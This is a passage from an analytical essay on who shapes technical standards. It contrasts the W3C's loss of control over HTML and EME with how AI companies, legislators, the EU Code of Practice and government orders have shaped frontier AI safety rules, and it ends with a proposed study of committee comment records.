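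W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* collects blog posts from the losing side. Ian Hickson, who had proposed the plan on Opera's behalf, wrote that every browser maker present supported some version of it but that other members "easily out-numbered" them. On one day of the workshop, the only spontaneous applause came when somebody suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the roadmap.

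Later that year all the main browser makers except Microsoft formed their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), and developed HTML there. *HTML Standards Process Returning from the Grave*, by the developers of WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, says that people working on the major browsers had "largely abandoned" the W3C's HTML group. By October 2006 no major browser had implemented XHTML 2.0, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly, and Berners-Lee conceded that HTML had to evolve gradually. The W3C adopted the WHATWG's text as the basis for HTML5 in 2007. Two years later the W3C announced, in *XHTML 2 Working Group Expected to Stop Work End of 2009*, that it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire and put more resources into HTML5.

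The two organisations then published competing versions of HTML for years. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla wrote the patent policy and governance structure that the WHATWG adopted in December 2017 (WHATWG, *Further working mode changes*). Under an agreement that the W3C announced in May 2019, the WHATWG maintains HTML and the W3C no longer publishes its own version. W3C members can still report problems and write tests, and the W3C turns periodic snapshots of the text into Recommendations. If the two sides can't settle a disagreement, the W3C's main remedy is to leave the agreement and publish a rival text, which browser makers could ignore as they ignored XHTML 2.0.

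This is strong evidence that a majority of participants can't make browser makers build something. It's weaker evidence about underrepresented groups, because the majority in 2004 doesn't seem to have represented them. The W3C's record names participants from IBM and Nokia, but no consumer or civil society groups. The browser makers' plan may also have won because it suited the people who write web pages. Brendan Eich of Mozilla argued that web authors could adopt new features only if their pages still worked in Internet Explorer, which most people then used. A browser maker that left the W3C to pursue something web authors disliked might have had less success.

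### EME in use before its approval

Companies were using EME long before W3C members voted on it. On 15 April 2013, fourteen months after Microsoft sent the first draft to the W3C, Park and Watson (2013) announced in *HTML5 Video at Netflix* that Netflix had begun streaming with EME on a Samsung laptop running Google's Chrome OS. Netflix still needed a small plug-in to encrypt messages to its servers. In June, Netflix's *HTML5 Video in IE 11 on Windows 8.1* (2013) reported that Microsoft's new browser could also encrypt these messages.

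EFF proposed its covenant nearly three years later. In his W3C post supporting EME, Berners-Lee suggested that historians might blame the covenant's failure partly on EME's "lack of leverage". Companies that already had a working product lost little if the W3C delayed its approval. He also pointed out the companies in the working group weren't the ones most likely to sue researchers. A film studio outside the group, for example, could presumably have sued even if every participant had signed the covenant.

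Being an implementer didn't guarantee influence either. Mozilla had a browser and a vote at the W3C, and it wanted film companies to stop locking videos to a single device. But Mozilla (2014) announced that Firefox would support EME because Google and Microsoft were already shipping it. Services that used DRM could account for more than 30% of North American download traffic, and Mozilla feared that viewers would switch browsers to use them. Companies whose products viewers wouldn't give up decided the matter, including Netflix, which makes no browser.

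Zak Rogoff of Defective by Design, a campaign against DRM, thought Berners-Lee had presented a false choice between abolishing DRM and approving it. He thought a refusal by the W3C would have weakened DRM's public standing, even if companies kept using it. Nobody can test this now, but the companies evidently valued approval, since they spent more than five years seeking it. One benefit, Halpin explains, was protection under the W3C's patent policy. The W3C therefore had something to offer in return for concessions, though probably not enough to win the covenant.

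### How researchers changed a web standard

The Battery Status API was a W3C specification that let a website read how much charge a visitor's device had left. A site could use this to turn off demanding features when the battery was low. Sites could also use it to track visitors, because two sites that saw the same unusual reading at the same moment could guess that it came from the same device.

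*Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) reports that the W3C rarely reviewed the privacy effects of its specifications before 2013. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, recounts that work on the privacy problem with Battery Status, a feature that lets websites read a device's battery level, led to a fix in Firefox and a change to the W3C's specification. In 2016 Englehardt and Narayanan, both at Princeton, reported after studying a million websites that some were misusing the feature. Mozilla decided that October to stop websites from using it. WebKit also removed its code for the feature, although Safari had never switched it on.

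These researchers succeeded by publishing evidence, which required no vote. But the browser makers also lost very little by making the change. gHacks' *Mozilla cuts website access to Battery API in Firefox 52* reports that Mozilla knew of no legitimate use of the feature on websites. Dropping EME, by contrast, would have cut Firefox users off from Netflix. Chrome and the browsers based on it kept the battery feature, so their users remained exposed. Researchers who wanted to publish similar evidence about EME's decryption modules risked a lawsuit under the DMCA.

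The episode also left W3C groups with guidelines for assessing privacy, so even an editor who has never met a privacy researcher has to consider the questions one would ask.

### What later rules took from company frameworks

AI developers were writing frontier safety frameworks before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies signed commitments to manage severe risks, including by publishing such frameworks. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring them. A comparison of the texts only partly supports what this order of events suggests, that the companies wrote the rules and the states copied them.

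*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, the general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

| Topic | Company frameworks | Risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Set thresholds that trigger tests and safeguards | Abstract, and not written for frontier AI |
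| Reasons for a threshold | Often missing | Organisations should justify their criteria |
| Meaning of a test result | Link to likelihood and severity often unclear | Link should be explicit |
| Serious incidents | Some set up reporting channels | The main general standards don't cover them explicitly |
| Outside testing | Some provide for it | Rarely included |
| Money and staff for risk management | Mostly vague | Organisations should provide enough |

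The companies contributed the parts specific to frontier models. The demand for reasons came from engineers and officials who had written standards for other industries, such as medical devices. According to Ziosi and colleagues, later proposals such as the EU's Code of Practice build indirectly on both, often without making clear which group contributed which parts. The source matters because a regulator that adopts a company's threshold without asking for the reasons behind it also adopts the company's judgement about acceptable risk.

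*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, compared six state bills with the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most burdensome bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. But it describes the process as "coevolution", in which companies, officials, academics and campaigners influenced one another. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill that failed, then chaired a working group on the EU Code. CSIS calls voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent", so nobody from poorer countries seems to have had a comparable role.

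Some provisions did not come from the companies. Most of the state bills define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and their threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Anthropic's proposal was the only text in the comparison that didn't require security measures, such as protecting a model's files from theft, so lawmakers didn't simply copy it.

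Companies have also been slow to carry out their own commitments. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. If companies neglect even promises they helped write, without enforcement they decide how far any text is followed, whoever drafted it.

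### California's SB 53 and the fight over audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned some of these promises into law in September 2025. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can penalize those that don't. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the law as a flexible structure whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

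The main duties in California's AI safety law apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. CSIS found only two, OpenAI and xAI, whose models exceed the computing threshold in public estimates. Developers often keep their computing figures secret, so outsiders can't be sure which companies the law covers.

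*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author and eleven other co-authors, describes California's approach as "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check their claims. Much of the law's content therefore comes from the companies' practices. But California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports, which gives other people a chance to influence what the law means in practice. The people who advise on these decisions also move between the state and the companies. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

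The clearest conflict between lawmakers and companies was over outside evaluation. CSIS traced the requirement through several texts:

| Text | What happened to mandatory outside evaluation |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Added in July 2025, then removed; developers must say whether they used an outside evaluator |
| New York RAISE Act | In the first version, then removed after fierce opposition; same disclosure rule as California |
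| Illinois SB 315 | Kept as a firm requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | Kept, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators |

California and New York fit the view that companies decide. Illinois doesn't fit it well, because CSIS found that largely the same companies had advised lawmakers throughout. Illinois acted later, so a changed political mood may explain the difference better than who took part. Still, companies that failed to defeat the requirement in Illinois can't avoid it by forming their own group as the browser makers did.

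An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to identify the reason for a defeat. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the part of the veto that CSIS quotes, Newsom objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models would give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models. Industry pressure may explain the veto better than the stated reason does, but there isn't enough evidence in the public record to prove it.

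### Refusing the EU's code

Independent chairs led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, but they couldn't make companies sign it. In July 2025 Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

The refusals had a more limited effect than the browser makers' departure in 2004. The AI Act still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But CSIS notes that the Act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to the Code. A company that refuses the Code can therefore propose its own reading of the law, which European officials accept or reject using the committee's text as the benchmark. The people who wrote that text therefore still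 have some influence over a company that refused to sign.

### What a government can force a company to do

The W3C could not make Google or Mozilla follow a Recommendation, as Berners-Lee stressed in the dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Governments can compel AI developers, as the American government did in June 2026.

On 12 June the US government issued an export control order that barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both, perhaps because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. It restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

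However, the order didn't come from a standards committee, and technical experts seem to have had little say in it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department formally made the decision, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president. They included former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI, the government's testing office, had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, with little effect on the outcome. That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

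So a government can overrule a developer without giving the public any more say. A union or a foreign government that wanted to influence the June decision would have needed a contact in the White House, which is much harder to get than a seat at the W3C. The order was also a poor substitute for a standard, because a ban on foreign users doesn't specify which tests the next developer's model has to pass. It worked only because Anthropic controlled access to its models, since no order could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

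Britain's AI Security Institute has influenced developers despite having no power to regulate them. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. The institute's staff, like the researchers who studied the battery feature, gained influence by finding faults, but they depend on the developers for access to unreleased models.

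The power of AI companies therefore depends on whether a text has legal force. Where it has none, as with the White House accord or the planned lab-run standards body, a company can leave or ignore it more easily than a browser maker could ignore a web standard, because an AI model will work even if no other developer follows the same rules. Where a law or an official refers to the text, a company has to influence the wording before it becomes binding, so a committee seat matters more. Companies have an advantage there too, because they often supply the first draft, as they did at JTC 21.

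### Records that could settle the question

Counting a committee's members can't show whether their presence changed the text. Researchers would need to know who proposed each clause, who asked for changes and which requests succeeded. Some of this information exists for EME. Halpin planned to analyse the specification's online repository, which records who edited each line, though the person who types a change may be acting on somebody else's request.

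A useful study would compare bodies that wrote about the same subject but had different members. Outside evaluation is a good subject, because California, New York, Illinois and the EU all considered it and reached different results. For each text, researchers could collect the successive drafts and the comments on them, sort the comments by sender and request, and record which the drafters accepted.

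Suppose one committee accepts 60% of the comments from companies and 30% of those from charities. The companies might have done better because of their seats, or because their comments were more practical or asked for smaller changes. If a second committee, on which charities hold more seats, accepted 50% of similar comments from charities, that would suggest that seats matter, unless its organisers were already more sympathetic to charities. But if the final clauses in both committees were close to the companies' existing frameworks, the companies would probably have decided the outcome in both.

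The researchers would then have to check what developers did. A clause that requires outside evaluation may have no effect if developers choose lenient evaluators, and a developer might hire strict evaluators without such a clause. The researchers would need records of who evaluated each model, what access the evaluators had, and whether the developer changed or delayed a release as a result.

The EU Code is the easiest place to start because its drafts are published, while JTC 21's secrecy would make it much harder to study. Once a standard is finished, the committee could publish each comment, the sender's affiliation and the committee's response without revealing anything about how to misuse a model.
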